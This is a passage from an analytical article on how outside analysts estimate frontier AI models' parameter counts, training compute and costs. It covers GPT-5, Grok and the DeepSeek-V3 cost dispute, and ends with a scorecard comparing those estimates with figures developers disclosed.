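| Claude Opus 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Four of the five models are estimated to be larger than GPT-4, whether GPT-4's size is taken from the leak or from the probe's own estimate. Claude Opus 4 is not, but it often declines to answer, so its estimate is probably far too low. Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-5 exceed the leaked size of 1.8 trillion parameters by only 10 to 20 percent, and each estimate could be off by a factor of 3. If the corrected estimate of 1.3 trillion for GPT-5 is right, it falls below the leaked size. Using the probe's own estimate for GPT-4 avoids some of these errors, but it exaggerates the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5,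 because GPT-4 declined about half the questions in the second-hardest tier and GPT-5 only about a quarter. The forecast seems more likely right than wrong, but one forecast, even a clearly correct one, is little evidence of whether 80 percent was the right probability.

Erdil also gave a 60 percent chance that frontier models would grow less than tenfold in the three years after the next generation's release, or until about 2028. Kimi K3, the largest model whose size outsiders can count, is 2.8 times as large as Kimi K2 from a year earlier. Three years at that rate would give 22-fold growth. Li's revised estimates show a similar increase, with GPT-5.5 2.4 times as large as GPT-5. Growth could therefore still exceed tenfold, although one year of growth from one developer is a weak basis for predicting three years across the field.

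An October 2025 forum post made a bolder guess, that GPT-5 had 4 to 40 billion active parameters. Its author assumed that OpenAI would not give away a model that performed better for its cost than the company's paid ones. OpenAI had just released gpt-oss-20b, with 3.6 billion active parameters, and gpt-oss-120b, with 5.1 billion. The author compared their benchmark scores with those of GPT-5 and its two smaller versions, nano and mini, which the author guessed had 0.5 to 3 billion and 3 to 6 billion. The author called all this highly speculative, and the order of the smaller models depended on which scores one used.

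OpenAI has published nothing that would confirm or rule out the guess that GPT-5 has 4 to 40 billion active parameters, but other estimates make the low end doubtful. Even if GPT-5 has only 614 billion total parameters, the bottom of Li's revised range, 4 billion active parameters would make its ratio of total to active parameters more than 150, compared with 23 for gpt-oss-120b. The high end is more plausible because 40 billion active parameters would make the ratio about 15 for a total of 614 billion, or 50 for Li's central estimate of 2 trillion.

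Prices don't rule out the high end either. A commenter on the post noted that an open-weight model with 35 billion active parameters sold for $0.40 per million input tokens. At the same price per active parameter, GPT-5's $1.25 would correspond to about 110 billion active parameters. If GPT-5 actually had 40 billion, OpenAI would be charging 2.7 times as much per active parameter as the open-weight model's seller, which a leading closed developer could plausibly do.

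### The cost of DeepSeek-V3

In the dispute over DeepSeek-V3, by contrast, the developer published its figures and outsiders doubted them. In its technical report of December 2024, DeepSeek said that training had taken 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, of which pre-training accounted for 2.664 million. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU hour, the total cost was $5.576 million. DeepSeek said this excluded earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. Because the figure was a rental price for one run, it also excluded salaries and the purchase of the company's chips.

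Many people nevertheless took the number as the whole cost of building a leading model, especially after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which US export rules barred it from buying. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of that generation, including types made for China, and had spent well over $1 billion on servers. OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. If so, DeepSeek's figure also left out the compute OpenAI had used to build those models.

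All of this is consistent with the $5.6 million figure, because a company can own a billion dollars' worth of servers and use a small part of them for two months on its final training run.

Outsiders can check whether the GPU-hours DeepSeek claimed would have been enough to train DeepSeek-V3. The model's training compute of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, spread over 2.664 million GPU-hours, comes to 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for each chip. An H800 matches an H100's arithmetic speed, so this is about 34 percent of its peak in 16-bit arithmetic, or 17 percent in the 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek mostly used. Neither figure is high for a large training run, so DeepSeek could have trained the model in the claimed hours without extraordinary engineering.

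The compute figure depends on active parameters, which anyone can confirm from the released weights, and on 14.8 trillion training tokens, a number for which DeepSeek is the only source. If the run had cost ten times as much at the same chip speed, DeepSeek would have trained on about 150 trillion tokens, far more than other open-weight developers were reporting at the time. A smaller understatement, say by half, would be much harder to detect.

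Later evidence mostly supports DeepSeek. LMSYS ran the model on H100s and reached speeds broadly similar to those DeepSeek had reported for its own servers, which suggests the company's engineering claims were honest. A 2025 paper in Nature put the additional cost of training R1 at $294,000, again for the final training alone. Patel told Sequoia Capital that DeepSeek had designed the experts in V3 for Hopper, the Nvidia generation that includes the H800. That fits the company's account but doesn't rule out H100s, which are also Hopper chips.

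Patel also argued that DeepSeek had not been ahead of Western labs in designing models around their chips. He thought the Western labs were doing similar work in secret, and cited GPT-4o, which came out earlier. If he is right about GPT-4o's size, outsiders saw DeepSeek's methods as a breakthrough partly because they had no published Western design to compare them with.

DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure is plausible, but nobody outside the company has audited the chip-hours behind it. Much of the dispute came from comparing the cost of one training run with a company's total spending. An analyst who estimated a closed lab's training compute by dividing its whole research budget by the price of a chip-hour would make the same mistake, and would badly underestimate how efficient the training was.

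### Which quantities outsiders got right

The scorecard below compares estimates with figures that developers have disclosed. In the rows marked "known model", the figure was public before anyone made the estimate, so these rows test the method, not a prediction.

| Quantity | Estimate | Method and date | Developer's figure | Who gave it | Estimate divided by figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widths of ada, babbage and babbage-002 | 1,024; 2,048; 1,536 | Output probabilities, 2024 | The same | OpenAI | 1.0 |
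| Total parameters, Grok 4.20 | 110 or 540 billion | Obscure facts, April 2026 | 500 billion | Musk | 0.2 or 1.1 |
| Tokens GPT-6 Astra can handle | 1.5 million | Rumor, July 2026 | 1.05 million | OpenAI | 1.4 |
| Training compute, DeepSeek-V2 | 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Benchmark scores, known model | 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | DeepSeek | 4.6 |
| Training compute, Llama 3 405B | 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Benchmark scores, known model | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Meta | 0.7 |
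| Active parameters, DeepSeek-V3 | 360 billion | Serving cost, known model | 37 billion | DeepSeek | 9.7 |
| Total parameters, GPT-4o | 200–720 billion | Several, 2024–2026 | None | – | – |
| Total parameters, GPT-4 | 1.8 trillion | Leaks, 2023 | None | – | – |
| Total parameters, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 400 billion | Price and speed, 2024 | None | – | – |
| Active parameters, GPT-5 | 4–40 billion | Price and benchmarks, 2025 | None | – | – |

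Only estimates of width have matched disclosed values exactly, and width is a poor guide to a model's size. Knowledge probes usually estimate total parameters within a factor of 2 when the model behaves normally and is no larger than the models used to fit the method, and within a factor of 10 in most other cases. Estimates of training compute from benchmark scores are typically off by about a factor of 2, but they have been tested only on developers that publish their compute. In the one test of estimating active parameters from serving costs, the result was barely within a factor of 10. No outside estimate of training tokens, training compute or efficiency gain for the leading closed models in the table has yet been checked against a developer's figure.

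The models that can test these estimates are not typical of the ones analysts most want to know about. OpenAI let researchers publish the widths of only small, old models. Open-weight developers reveal their models' sizes because they release everything needed to run them, and their models make up the whole reference line. Musk had a reason to publicize a small size for Grok, since it makes the model look efficient. A developer whose model was surprisingly large for its scores would have more reason to say nothing, so the disclosed sizes may make closed models look smaller and more efficient than they usually are.

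Publishing several estimates of one model also improves the chance that one will be right. The four estimates for Grok 4.20 range from 110 to 689 billion parameters, so almost any plausible disclosure would have been close to one of them. In a fair test, an analyst would choose one scoring rule and publish one estimate before the developer disclosed the size. xAI has already disclosed the size of Grok V9-Medium, so a blind test on that model would now depend on trusting the analyst not to use the disclosed figure.
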